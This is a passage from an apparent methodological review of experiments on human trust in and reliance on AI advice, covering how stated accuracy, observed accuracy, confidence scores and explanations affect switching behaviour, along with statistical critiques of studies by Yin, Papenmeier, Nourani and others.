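This choice can change whether a person counts as over-relying or under-relying. If the officer can distinguish salaried from self-employed applicants, the appropriate reliance level is 0.50, and she over-relies at 0.60. If we treat every case as its own kind, the rational decision-maker switches in exactly the 20 cases where the classifier is right. The appropriate level becomes 20/30, or 0.67, and the officer under-relies. If she can't distinguish any kinds, her best strategy is always to follow the classifier, since it is right in two-thirds of the disagreements. The appropriate level is then 1, and she under-relies by 0.40.

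The framework also assumes that the decision-maker knows how often each source is right. Participants in the hotel review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues could not have known this, because they received no accuracy figure and no feedback beyond two practice reviews. The benchmark can still show how much better they might have done with that knowledge, but falling short of it doesn't make them irrational. The score also leaves out the effort of examining a case, unless the researcher adds a penalty for it.

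In this framework, the benchmark is the performance of a rational decision-maker who already makes perfect use of the case and the AI's answer. An explanation derived from the case and the answer can't raise that benchmark, so it can only help real people get closer to it.

Researchers can calculate outcome-based rates without assuming anything about what participants could have noticed, which makes these rates useful for comparing groups. If researchers randomly assign people to see explanations or not and give both groups the same cases, errors that nobody could have spotted affect both groups alike, so a difference in RSR is good evidence that explanations changed what people did. An RSR of 0.60 alone is weak evidence that people were careless, because some of their mistakes may have been reasonable given what they knew. To show that they should have chosen differently, researchers need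 a rational benchmark and a convincing account of what participants could have known.

### When following advice is a sign of trust

Following an AI's advice is evidence of trust if a person has something to lose when the advice is wrong and follows it because she expects it to be right. People also follow advice for other reasons, and researchers can't determine a person's reason from any of the measures above.

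People sometimes follow AI advice to save effort. A participant who accepts every recommendation to finish early may have no opinion of the AI at all. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They over-rely less when a mistake would be embarrassing, as in an email to their boss, than when they are judging the tone of a tweet. Researchers can test for this by raising the bonus for correct answers. If people reject more bad advice when a correct answer earns a dollar instead of ten cents, part of their earlier reliance was probably a way to avoid work, since the AI hasn't changed.

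People may also follow an AI because they have little choice, as when a bank requires an officer to follow the classifier. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists time pressure and training among the influences on reliance, and cites several studies in which people over-relied on AI more when tasks were harder. A participant who can't tell a real hotel review from a fake one loses nothing by following the AI, because she would otherwise have to guess.

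People can follow advice they don't trust much because they calculate that it is their best option. Suppose one officer believes that the classifier is right in 55 percent of the cases where they disagree, and another believes that it is right in 99 percent. If each chooses the answer she thinks is more likely to be right, both always follow the classifier and have a switch fraction of 1. The second officer clearly trusts it, but the first expects it to be wrong in almost half of these cases and follows it only because she thinks her own judgment is slightly worse. Schemmer and colleagues give a similar example, in which a client distrusts a bank adviser but decides that taking the advice is still the best option. A researcher could distinguish the two officers by asking them before each final answer how likely the advice is to be right.

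Recording what people do before they decide also helps. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people looking up information with a chatbot, recorded whether participants gave the same answer as the chatbot and whether they checked facts for themselves. Someone who agrees with a chatbot after reading three websites is less vulnerable to its errors than someone who agrees at once, but an agreement fraction would count them the same.

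Comparing questionnaire answers with behavior shows roughly how closely trust and reliance are related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's scores on a scale of trust and intention to believe the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations. The scores accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in following. People who used the underlying evidence more in their decisions tended to have lower scores, perhaps because checking made them more skeptical or because skeptical people check more.

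In the hotel review experiment, explanations raised RAIR but had no detectable effect on trust, so people can change how they use advice without reporting a change in trust. Participants who trusted the classifier more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they followed it more both when it was right and when it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues treat trust as the cause of this pattern. However, participants rated their trust after judging all 16 reviews, so some may have inferred their trust from how often they had followed the classifier.

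## Experiments that change how accurate the AI is or is said to be

Jacovi and colleagues proposed changing an AI's accuracy to test whether people's trust in it is warranted. Some researchers instead change only what they tell participants about its accuracy.

### Five ways to change accuracy

The easiest method is to change the stated accuracy. For example, two groups of loan officers see the same advice on the same applications, but one group reads that the classifier is 60 percent accurate and the other reads that it is 90 percent accurate. Only the stated accuracy differs, so researchers can attribute a significant difference in trust to it. However, the classifier performs equally well for both groups, so researchers can't tell from the result whether trust changes with actual performance.

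Researchers can change the accuracy participants observe by choosing which cases they see. If a classifier was right about 800 of 1,000 past applications, researchers can show one group 20 applications with 18 correct predictions and another group 20 with 12. The classifier stays the same and every prediction is genuine. But the two groups judge different applications, and the ones the classifier gets wrong may also be harder for people.

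Training a worse model produces realistic errors and lets both groups judge the same applications. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) used a classifier that decided whether a passage came from a history or a computer science textbook. Its training data covered only the first 70 percent of each book, so it lacked words that appeared only in later chapters. But a worse model can also differ in other ways, such as its confidence or its explanations.

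A researcher can also invert some of an accurate model's predictions, for example by changing "will repay" to "will default" for chosen applicants. This sets the accuracy exactly without changing the cases, but an explanation of the original prediction won't fit the inverted one. Honeycutt and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the model itself. They made the words "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", which had been strong evidence for computer science, count as evidence for history.

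Finally, researchers can script the AI's outputs instead of using a model. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), a simulated AI gave eight suggestions in each condition. Five were the best available target, two were mediocre and one was the worst. With half a point for each mediocre suggestion, its accuracy was (5 + 1 + 0) / 8, or 75 percent. A script keeps the cases constant and lets researchers place errors wherever they want, but they have to invent the errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than those of a real system.

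### Avoiding deception

Scripts and inverted labels usually require researchers to mislead participants, who believe they are working with a real AI. In an experiment on finding faces in photographs, Honeycutt and colleagues also told some participants that the AI learned from their corrections, and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated itself. The AI's outputs were the same for everyone, so a real improvement couldn't affect the results. But the participants who were told this agreed only slightly that the AI used their feedback correctly (4.71 out of 7 on average). If many participants doubt what researchers tell them, the experiment will underestimate the effect of that information. Deception may also harm later research, because people who take part in many online studies may stop believing what they read.

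Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, told participants different accuracies without lying. They trained four models, which made correct predictions for 60, 70, 90 and 95 percent of 500 people held out of the training data. They then chose 40 other cases for which all four models made identical predictions, so each participant read the true accuracy of one model but everyone received the same advice.

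Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) point out in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* that a model's accuracy depends on the data used to test it. A loan classifier might classify 90 percent of salaried applicants correctly but only 60 percent of self-employed ones, and a researcher could truthfully quote either figure as the model's accuracy.

An accuracy figure can be true and still mislead participants. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), participants read that an AI was 85 percent accurate, and the researchers chose practice cases for which this was correct. The model's accuracy was 70.8 percent on all the training data and 66.5 percent on all the test data. The inflated figure suited the study's purpose, which was to test whether a good first impression would make people rely too heavily on the AI. But participants would naturally have taken it as a forecast of how the AI would perform later.

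### Stated accuracy before and after feedback

Yin and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments on Mechanical Turk. Participants read about someone who had attended a real speed-dating event, including how that person had rated their date's intelligence, sincerity and other qualities. In 40 two-stage trials, they predicted whether the person wanted to see the date again. They received no feedback on individual cases, but after the first 20 they saw how accurate they and the model had been on those cases.

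In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,994 participants to read that the model's accuracy was 60, 70, 90 or 95 percent, or to read no figure. The model was right on 16 of the first 20 cases for every group, so everyone's feedback screen showed a model accuracy of 80 percent. The researchers calculated the agreement fraction (how often final answers matched the model's) and the switch fraction (how often people adopted the model's answer after disagreeing with it). In an exit survey, participants rated from 1 to 10 how much they had trusted the model in each half of the experiment.

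The table shows η² (eta squared), the share of the variation among participants that stated accuracy accounted for.

| Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.036 | 0.007 |
| Switch fraction | 0.061 | 0.014 |
| Self-reported trust | 0.049 | 0.008 |

All six effects were statistically significant, but none was large. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in switching before the feedback and just over 1 percent afterward. Before the feedback, people who read that the model was 60 or 70 percent accurate behaved much like those who read no figure, while those who read 90 or 95 percent followed the model more often.

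The trust ratings are weaker evidence than the behavior because participants rated their first-half trust only at the end of the experiment. By then they knew how the model had performed, and their memory of their earlier trust may have changed to match that performance.

The researchers also explored how the agreement fraction changed after the feedback. It rose in every group, even among people who had been told the model was 90 or 95 percent accurate and then learned that it had been only 80 percent accurate. This is better explained by people comparing the model's accuracy with their own than with the stated figure, which should have lowered agreement in these groups. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had been at least as accurate as the model in the first half. But everyone saw the feedback, so some of the increase could have come from practice or fatigue.

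### Changing what people observe

In their second experiment, Yin and colleagues tested whether stated accuracy would still matter if the model did very badly or very well. They recruited 757 new participants and told some that the model was 60 percent accurate and others that it was 90 percent accurate. For about half the participants, the model was right on 11 of the first 20 cases (55 percent), and for the rest it was right on all 20.

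Before feedback, the AI's stated accuracy affected switching in both versions. After feedback, it still had a significant effect among people who saw the AI get every answer right (p < 0.001), but not among those who saw it get 55 percent right (p = 0.515).

People who read that the model was 90 percent accurate and then saw it get 55 percent of cases right had good reason to doubt the stated figure, because a model that accurate has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting 11 or fewer of 20 cases right. The chance that a 60 percent accurate model gets all 20 right is also below 1 in 10,000, yet stated accuracy still affected people who saw a perfect record. Participants therefore didn't simply discard a figure that their experience contradicted.

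Neither experiment could show how observed accuracy itself affects trust, because everyone in the first observed the same accuracy, 80 percent, and the two versions of the second used different cases. Comparing how often people agree with models of different quality would not have solved this, because agreement depends on a model's accuracy even when people ignore its advice. Suppose a participant is right 65 percent of the time, ignores the advice, and makes errors unrelated to the model's. She will agree with a perfect model in 65 percent of cases, but with a model that is right 55 percent of the time in only about 52 percent. Comparing how often people switch to the model's answer has a similar problem. A worse model is more often wrong when it disagrees with a participant, so she may switch less because she recognizes its errors, not because she trusts it less in general.

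The third experiment avoided this by varying observed accuracy only in the first half. Yin and colleagues assigned 1,042 people to a model that was right on 55, 80 or 100 percent of the first 20 cases, with a stated accuracy of 50 or 90 percent. In the second half, all six groups saw the same cases with the same predictions, 80 percent of which were right, so any difference between groups in how often they followed the model there must have come from what they had seen or read earlier.

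People followed the model more often if it had done better in the first half, whichever stated accuracy they had read. The effect on switching was clear in both cases (p < 0.001), and self-reported trust showed the same pattern. This is evidence that people's trust depends on a model's performance and not just on its stated accuracy. However, participants learned about that performance mainly from a percentage on the feedback screen. Unlike the stated accuracy, this percentage described cases they had just judged and appeared beside their own score, but the researchers still supplied it. People who have to discover an AI's errors for themselves may respond differently.

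### What a null result can show

In the second experiment, stated accuracy had no significant effect among people who saw 55 percent accuracy, when the stated figures were 60 and 90 percent. In the third experiment, it had a significant effect at the same observed accuracy, with stated figures of 50 and 90 percent. Yin and colleagues suspect that the smaller gap between the stated figures in the second experiment produced an effect too small for them to detect.

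A null result (one that is not statistically significant) means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with an effect large enough to matter. The second experiment compared groups of about 190 people, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.2 standard deviations in either direction for the difference between groups. If stated accuracy really changed switching by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment of this size would give a null result about half the time.

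In the first experiment, about half the participants earned ten cents for each correct final answer, up to $4, and the others received only a flat fee of $1.50. The bonus had no significant effect on switching (p = 0.11). With about 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error was only about 0.09 standard deviations. Judging from the published figures, the bonus changed switching by at most about 0.16 standard deviations. This suggests that small bonuses make little difference to how often people follow an AI in this kind of task.

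In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) wondered whether people make poor use of accuracy figures because percentages mean little to them. They got a null result with loan applications. In their main experiment, 281 people judged ten applications in two-stage trials, with advice from a system that was right on seven. One group saw only the advice. Another also read that the system was 75 percent accurate. A third read this figure with an analogy, such as that the system was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the punctuality of French trains or the AstraZeneca covid vaccine.

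Neither the figure nor the analogies had a significant effect on any measure of reliance. But the groups with and without the figure had only about 90 people each, so the margin of error was about 0.3 standard deviations. The experiment could easily have missed an effect like those in the speed-dating experiments. The choice of 75 percent also made an effect less likely. In the first experiment by Yin and colleagues, people who read that the model was 70 percent accurate followed it about as often as those who read nothing about its accuracy, perhaps because people assume a similar accuracy when they have no information.

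The analogies may even have made people less accurate. People who read them got 48 percent of their final answers right, compared with 55 percent for people who read only the figure and 54 percent for people who read neither. He and colleagues suggest that thinking about late trains or wrong forecasts made the system seem riskier. In a follow-up, 248 people each saw all three analogies, and how much they relied on the system didn't depend on which one they were reading, although they knew far more about weather forecasts than French trains. The follow-up couldn't test whether the analogies had caused the lower accuracy, because everyone in it read them.

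Everyone could have reached 70 percent accuracy by always following the system. He and colleagues think that participants understood the figure well enough but overestimated their own ability. The study didn't ask participants to estimate their own accuracy, so this remains a guess, but it is plausible because whether switching to the system's answer helps depends on the person's accuracy as well as the system's.

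### Whether more switching means more trust

Suppose a participant is right 65 percent of the time and the model is right 90 percent of the time, with independent errors. In 100 cases, they disagree 38 times on average. The model is right in 31.5 of these (35 × 0.9), and she is right in 6.5 (65 × 0.1). When they disagree, the probability that the model is right is therefore 31.5 / 38, or 0.83. If the model is right only 60 percent of the time, they disagree 47 times and it is right in 21, so the probability falls to 0.45. In general, for a model with accuracy a and a person with accuracy h, it is

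P(model right | disagreement) = a(1 − h) / [a(1 − h) + h(1 − a)]

A participant who wants only to be right and knows both accuracies would never switch to the 60 percent model's answer and would always switch to the 90 percent model's. Her switch fraction would rise from 0 to 1 even if nothing in her attitude to AI changed except her belief about its accuracy.

Average switching in the first speed-dating experiment was between these extremes. It was about 30 percent for people who read no accuracy figure, according to He and colleagues. People could still have been calculating, because they could have had different opinions of their own accuracy or felt surer about some dates than others. Someone who is 95 percent sure of an answer should keep it even when a model that is right 90 percent of the time disagrees, since the probability that the model is right is then only 0.32. A group of people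 making such judgments could easily average 30 or 50 percent.

The participants were probably less accurate than they thought. In Rechkemmer and Yin's study, which used the same speed-dating task, people's first answers were right only 53.6 percent of the time in the first half. When someone that accurate disagrees with a model that is right 60 percent of the time, the model is still more likely to be right, with a probability of about 0.56. Participants who knew this would have followed the 60 percent model as readily as the 90 percent one.

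More switching may therefore show only that people believed the accuracy figure. In Lee and See's account, beliefs help form trust, so this is still relevant to trust. But to show that an attitude affects behavior separately from beliefs about accuracy, researchers would have to find that people with the same beliefs rely on an AI to different degrees.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured these beliefs directly by repeatedly asking 240 participants how likely they thought a simulated AI was to be right next time. Participants did ten trials in each of three tasks. The AI was right 30 percent of the time on grammar, 60 percent on travel planning and 90 percent on questions about pictures. In each trial, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them, and then learned the correct answer.

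The researchers compared these reports with Bayes' rule, which gives the ideal way to revise a belief in light of evidence. Under their version of the rule, an outcome should change someone's belief by

Δm = (f − m) / (n + t)

Here m is the person's belief before the outcome, f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of outcomes so far, and n is the weight of the starting belief, measured in earlier cases. Suppose an officer starts out believing that the AI is right 80 percent of the time, and n is 9. One correct answer should raise that belief by (1 − 0.8) / 10, or 2 percentage points, and one error should lower it by 8. To estimate n for each participant, the researchers asked participants in advance what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right or wrong. People revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required.

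Participants' beliefs about the AI were a better predictor of whether they would delegate to it than their confidence in themselves, which supports the idea that people rely on an AI largely because they expect it to be right. But the researchers didn't assign the beliefs at random, so a general liking for the AI could have raised both the beliefs and the delegation. Each task also had its own fixed accuracy, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of a 30 percent success rate from the effect of grammar questions.

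Experience in one task affected what people expected in the next. If someone's belief was 10 points higher at the end of a task, their starting belief for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher. This could be a problem for people who use a single chatbot for many purposes, since a chatbot's skill at answering questions about pictures is a poor predictor of its skill at grammar.

### When the model reports its confidence

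An accuracy figure describes a model's average performance, but many models can also estimate how likely each prediction is to be right. Rechkemmer and Yin tested how people combine the two. They assigned 1,224 participants to eight groups, one for each combination of stated accuracy (60 or 90 percent), observed accuracy in the first half of the experiment (55 or 95 percent), and low or high confidence scores (0.5 to 0.8 or 0.8 to 1). As in the third experiment by Yin and colleagues, everyone saw the same predictions in the second half. After each final answer, participants also rated how likely the model's prediction was to be right.

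The table shows the effects Rechkemmer and Yin calculated for the second half. Each number is the difference, in standard deviations, between the high and low versions. Bold marks effects whose 95 percent confidence intervals exclude zero.

| What the researchers varied | Belief that the prediction was right | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | **0.56** | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
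| Stated accuracy | **0.27** | **0.15** | **0.19** | 0.10 |
| Observed accuracy | **0.45** | **0.35** | **0.75** | **0.77** |

High confidence scores made people think the predictions were more likely to be right, but barely changed how often people followed the predictions or how much trust they reported. This seems to contradict the idea that beliefs about accuracy drive switching. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that a belief may have to cross a threshold before it changes a decision. In some groups, high confidence raised people's estimates of how likely the predictions were to be right by about 7 percentage points in the first half. Someone whose estimate rises from 60 to 67 percent would follow the model at both levels.

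The belief ratings may also be misleading. The model's confidence and the participants' ratings both used a scale from 0 to 1, so people could have simply copied the number on the screen. They also gave the rating after their final answer and were told on screen that the rating implied how sure they were of that answer, so some may have adjusted it to justify their choice. Asking for the rating before the final answer, on a different scale, would give a better test.

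The experiment also helps explain the null result at 55 percent. To show that the effect of stated accuracy depends on observed accuracy, researchers have to test the difference between the effects in the two groups, which statisticians call an interaction. Finding a significant effect in one group and none in the other isn't enough, so the earlier null result couldn't establish this by itself. Rechkemmer and Yin tested the interaction and found that a higher stated accuracy increased switching and self-reported trust only when observed accuracy was high. The two effects on switching differed by 0.41 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.64). Stated accuracy therefore seems to matter less after the AI performs poorly.

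### When the errors come

Two AIs with the same accuracy can make different impressions if one makes its mistakes early. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) tested this with 40 photographs of insects, spiders and similar animals. A simulated AI named the animal in each photograph and highlighted the parts that supposedly supported its answer. It got 19 right and 21 wrong. Some participants saw all the correct answers first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. The researchers analyzed data from 111 people, who were either novices or had studied entomology (the science of insects) for at least a year. Participants rated their trust after every five photographs and received no feedback.

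The order made no significant difference to the novices' trust. They trusted the AI in both versions and greatly overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't tell which answers were wrong. The experienced participants reported much higher average trust when the correct answers came first.

That average is weak evidence of a lasting first impression. The order of the answers would change it greatly even for someone whose trust always equaled the AI's accuracy so far, and who therefore ended with the same trust in either order. If the correct answers came first, her eight ratings would start at 100 percent and fall to 47.5, with an average of about 80. If the wrong answers came first, they would start at 0 and rise to 47.5, with an average of about 17.

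The results from the end of the session are better evidence, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 photographs. Experienced participants who had seen the correct answers first still gave higher estimates of the AI's accuracy. Those who had seen the errors first regained little trust as the AI improved. Of these 27 people, only eight said their trust had increased, while 11 said they had distrusted the AI throughout. On the final trust questionnaire, however, the effect of order was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

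Yin and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Yu and colleagues in which people used an automated system to find faulty items on a simulated production line. The 2016 study found that people's trust settled at a level that reflected the system's accuracy, and the 2017 study found that failures affected trust more than successes did. Reacting more strongly to failures can be rational. Under the rule that Biswas and colleagues used, the officer who believes that a classifier is right 80 percent of the time should lower her estimate four times as much after an error as she raises it after a correct answer. To show that people overreact to errors, researchers therefore have to compare people's reactions with those the rule prescribes, not just with their reactions to successes.

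### When accuracy stays the same but seems to change

Honeycutt and colleagues kept the AI's accuracy at 80 percent in every round of three experiments and asked people to estimate it after each round. In the experiment on finding faces, 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs. Some only marked whether the AI was right, while others also corrected its errors by deleting boxes or drawing new ones around faces.

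In the new experiment, correcting the AI had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy (the paper gives p = 0.050 for accuracy), although the paper's abstract reports that it lowered both. People who corrected the boxes said that the AI had changed more for the worse, but this result came from a single question and was barely significant. An earlier study by the same team had found stronger effects, so the question remains open.

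The clearer finding is that people's estimates of the AI's accuracy changed over time, although the accuracy itself did not. In the experiment with faces, the estimates fell between the first and third rounds. They rose in two experiments with textbook passages, which had 144 and 94 participants. The second varied the order of the batches, so easier passages at the end probably didn't cause the rise.

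Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people grow more critical of an AI that misses faces because those mistakes are obvious, but gradually accept its reasoning about passages because the importance of a word is partly a matter of opinion. They didn't randomly assign people to photographs or passages, and the tasks differed in other ways. For instance, the passages came with a list of the words that had most influenced the AI, while the photographs had only boxes around the faces. Whatever the cause, trust can rise or fall during a session even when the AI doesn't change, so researchers who want to know how people respond when an AI gets better or worse need a control group whose AI stays the same.

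## Experiments that vary accuracy and explanations together

A useful explanation should raise trust in an accurate AI and lower trust in an inaccurate one. Testing this requires changing both the explanations and the AI's accuracy, so some researchers change both in the same experiment.

### Factorial designs and interactions

In a factorial design, researchers vary two or more things, called factors, and assign people to each combination of them. With the loan classifier, they could combine two levels of accuracy with two displays, one with an explanation and one without, to make four groups. Suppose the groups' average trust ratings, out of 7, are as follows.

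| Accuracy | No explanation | Explanation | Effect of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6 | 5.2 | +0.6 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 3.4 | −0.6 |

A main effect is the effect of one factor averaged over the levels of the other. Here the main effect of explanations is zero, because they raise trust in the good classifier as much as they lower it in the poor one. A researcher who reported only this average would conclude that explanations made no difference, even though they moved trust in the right direction for both classifiers.

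The interaction is the difference between the two effects, 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2. Explanations widen the gap in trust between the two classifiers by this same amount, from 0.6 to 1.8 points. A positive interaction therefore means that explanations make people's trust depend more on the AI's accuracy.

Interactions are hard to measure precisely. If each of the four groups has n people and the ratings have a standard deviation of σ, the standard error is σ/√n for a main effect and 2σ/√n for the interaction. So an experiment needs four times as many people to estimate the interaction as precisely as a main effect, and few have that many.

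### Offensive tweets with highlighted words

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, combined three levels of accuracy with three kinds of explanation. Participants imagined managing the social media accounts of a company with teenage and young adult customers, and had to identify offensive tweets. Of the 327 people who took part online, 286 gave usable answers. Each person belonged to one of nine groups of about 32.

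Participants first judged 15 tweets alone. They then judged 15 tweets described as "very similar", each with a classifier's label. These were the same tweets, so the researchers could see which answers people changed.

The best classifier, a neural network, labeled 97 percent of tweets correctly. The second was a simpler model that gave each word a weight, and the researchers reduced its accuracy to 76 percent by turning every weight into +1 or −1. They trained the third on reversed labels, which made it right only 3 percent of the time.

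The explanations were four highlighted words in each tweet. Some participants saw words that had driven the classifier's decision, some saw random words, and some saw no highlights. To check fidelity, meaning how well the highlights reflected the classifier's decision, the researchers gave the classifiers only the highlighted words. With the faithful highlights, the classifiers produced the same label as for the whole tweet at least 97 percent of the time. With random words they did so 72 to 77 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent expected by chance, because four words are more than a quarter of a typical tweet and sometimes include the important ones. The random highlights therefore still carried some information about the decision, which may have made the effect of fidelity look smaller than it is.

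The researchers measured self-reported trust by averaging all 19 items of Körber's questionnaire, although not all of them are about trust. Their main behavioral measure was the share of times people switched to the classifier's answer when their own was right and the classifier's was wrong.

| Accuracy | Highlighted words | Self-reported trust | Felt understanding | Rated predictability | Followed the AI into error |
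|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | Faithful | 2.7 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 0.36 |
| 97% | Random | 2.7 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 0.17 |
| 97% | None | 3.0 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 0.06 |
| 76% | Faithful | 2.6 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.12 |
| 76% | Random | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.13 |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 0.11 |
| 3% | Faithful | 1.9 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.07 |
| 3% | Random | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.07 |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 0.09 |

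Accuracy affected self-reported trust more than explanations did. Averaged over the three explanation conditions, trust was 2.8 for the classifier with 97 percent accuracy, 2.5 for the one with 76 percent and 2.0 for the one with 3 percent. Averaged over the classifiers, trust was 2.5 without highlights, 2.4 with faithful highlights and 2.3 with random ones. Highlights did not raise trust in any of the classifiers. Both kinds lowered it for the most accurate classifier, only random highlights lowered it for the middle one, and neither kind made a difference for the least accurate.

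Papenmeier and colleagues conclude that the effect of an explanation depends on the classifier's accuracy, but they compared pairs of groups and did not test the interaction between explanation and accuracy. Faithful highlights lowered trust by 0.3 points at 97 percent accuracy and did not change it at 76 percent. Judging from the published standard deviations, this 0.3-point difference has a margin of error of about 0.33 points, so it could be due to chance. Faithful highlights also showed no sign of helping people tell the two classifiers apart. People trusted the more accurate classifier more by 0.4 points without highlights, but by only 0.1 with faithful ones.

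The researchers suggest that faithful explanations lowered trust in the best classifier because people expect an AI to reason as they do. The highlights didn't match this expectation, since the network relies on statistical associations between words and labels. Someone who sees only a correct label can assume that the AI understood the tweet. This fits the ratings of understanding, in which people felt they understood the best classifier slightly better without an explanation.

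People seem to have treated the question about predictability as one about whether the AI was right. The worst classifier always gave the opposite label to the best one, so the two were equally predictable. Anyone who noticed could have reversed the worst classifier's labels and been right 97 percent of the time. Yet people rated its predictability at about 2 and the best one's at about 3. Predictability is one of the items in the trust score, so part of that score may reflect a general opinion of the AI.

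### One chance to follow the AI into error

With the best classifier, people who saw no highlights reported the most trust but followed its errors in only 6% of their chances to do so. People who saw faithful highlights reported less trust but followed its errors in 36%. Papenmeier and colleagues found this difference in behavior significant and took it as evidence that the trust people report can differ from how they behave.

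But Papenmeier and colleagues note that a classifier this accurate gave each participant only one chance to adopt a wrong label. In *Trust in automated decision making*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, Papenmeier (2019) explains that the sets of tweets were drawn so that each classifier's accuracy on a set was within 10 percentage points of its overall accuracy. The best classifier could therefore make at most one error in a set of 15 tweets.

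If all 32 or so people in a group had one chance, 0.36 represents 11 or 12 people and 0.06 represents two. By Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, random variation alone would produce a gap that large in about one in 200 experiments. If half the participants had a set without any errors, the counts become about six out of 16 and one out of 16, and the p-value rises to about 0.08. Nine groups can form 36 pairs, but the researchers adjusted their significance threshold for only nine comparisons. Adjusting for all 36 would require a p-value below 0.0014, and neither p-value is that low.

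The experiment used only ten sets of tweets, so the figures for the best classifier depend on people's reactions to at most ten wrong labels. The figures for the worst classifier are much more precise, because it made 14 or 15 errors in every set. Papenmeier points out in the thesis that people followed the best classifier without highlights less than they followed the worst one. This comparison means little, since one more person following the best classifier would have raised its figure from 0.06 to about 0.09, as high as any figure for the worst. People also sometimes change their minds for no visible reason. Even when the best classifier's label matched their right answer, they switched to the wrong one in 2 or 3 percent of cases.

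The researchers suggest that people follow advice without much thought but reflect when they fill in a questionnaire. They cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people complied with a request more often if it came with any reason, even an empty one. If this fully explained the results, random highlights should have worked as well as faithful ones. The figures were 0.17 and 0.36 respectively, but with so few chances the difference could easily be due to luck.

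The same team ran a larger study on the subject, *It's Complicated* (2022). Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effects of human-centered AI explanations on trust and reliance*, cite it as evidence that self-reported trust can be a poor predictor of reliance, so the general finding of a gap between ratings and behavior has support beyond the 2019 experiment. The larger study does not make the earlier figures for the best classifier any more precise. A good test of those figures would give each person many errors to accept or reject.

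### Explanations that make sense to people

Random words are unfaithful to the classifier and also look senseless, and either property could lower trust. Of these two properties, *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) varied only how much sense the explanations made. The researchers showed 60 students 40 photographs of cats and dogs, with labels from a simulated classifier that was right 95 or 70 percent of the time. One group saw boxes around distinguishing features such as ears and snouts, another saw boxes around the background or a plain patch of fur, and a third saw no boxes. The researchers had drawn the boxes by hand and revised them until test viewers clearly agreed on which ones made sense.

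The experiment measured perceived accuracy, not trust. Students predicted whether the classifier would label each of 50 new photographs correctly, then estimated its accuracy as a percentage. On both measures, students who had seen senseless boxes rated the classifier as less accurate than those who had seen no boxes. Students who had seen sensible boxes did not rate it as more accurate than those who had seen none. The type of explanation accounted for 28.5 percent of the variation in the predictions and 13 percent of the variation in the estimates.

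The students could easily tell cats from dogs, so they could see exactly how often the classifier was right. Boxes marking irrelevant parts of the photographs still lowered their estimates of its accuracy, perhaps because the students expected a classifier that relied on grass to fail on other photographs. That would be a reasonable inference, since a real classifier that relies on grass may well fail when the background changes.

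Nourani and colleagues found no interaction, but their experiment could have missed even a large one. With only ten students in each of the six groups, the margin of error for an interaction between two types of explanation and the two levels of accuracy is about 1.3 standard deviations. The result is therefore only weak evidence that senseless boxes do as much harm to a good classifier as to a fairly poor one.

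There was no real classifier, so the boxes could not be faithful or unfaithful to one. People reacted to how plausible the boxes looked, which is all they can judge in ordinary use. A bank's customer can see that "existing debt" is a sensible reason to refuse a loan, but not whether the classifier based its decision on it. An explanation's fidelity to the classifier can affect her trust only if it changes how the explanation looks or what she learns from it over time.

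To separate the effects of faithfulness and plausibility, researchers would need a factorial design with four kinds of explanation: faithful and plausible, faithful but implausible, unfaithful but plausible, and neither. Unfaithful but plausible explanations are the most worrying, because they could lead people to give the AI trust it doesn't deserve. Papenmeier and colleagues recommend testing whether people accept such explanations. Their own experiment couldn't test this because its unfaithful explanations highlighted random words, which few people would find convincing.

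### Confidence scores compared with explanations

An AI's accuracy can also vary from case to case within a single session. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, used this variation to test whether people know when to follow the AI. In their first experiment, 72 people on Mechanical Turk predicted from census records whether someone earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They gained five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

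The AI's confidence in its predictions ranged from 50 to 100 percent and closely matched how often it was right. Half the participants saw this confidence for each case. They chose the AI's answer more often when its confidence was high, especially above 80 percent, while the others chose it about equally often at every level. Showing confidence had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to hand the case to the AI before they saw its prediction.

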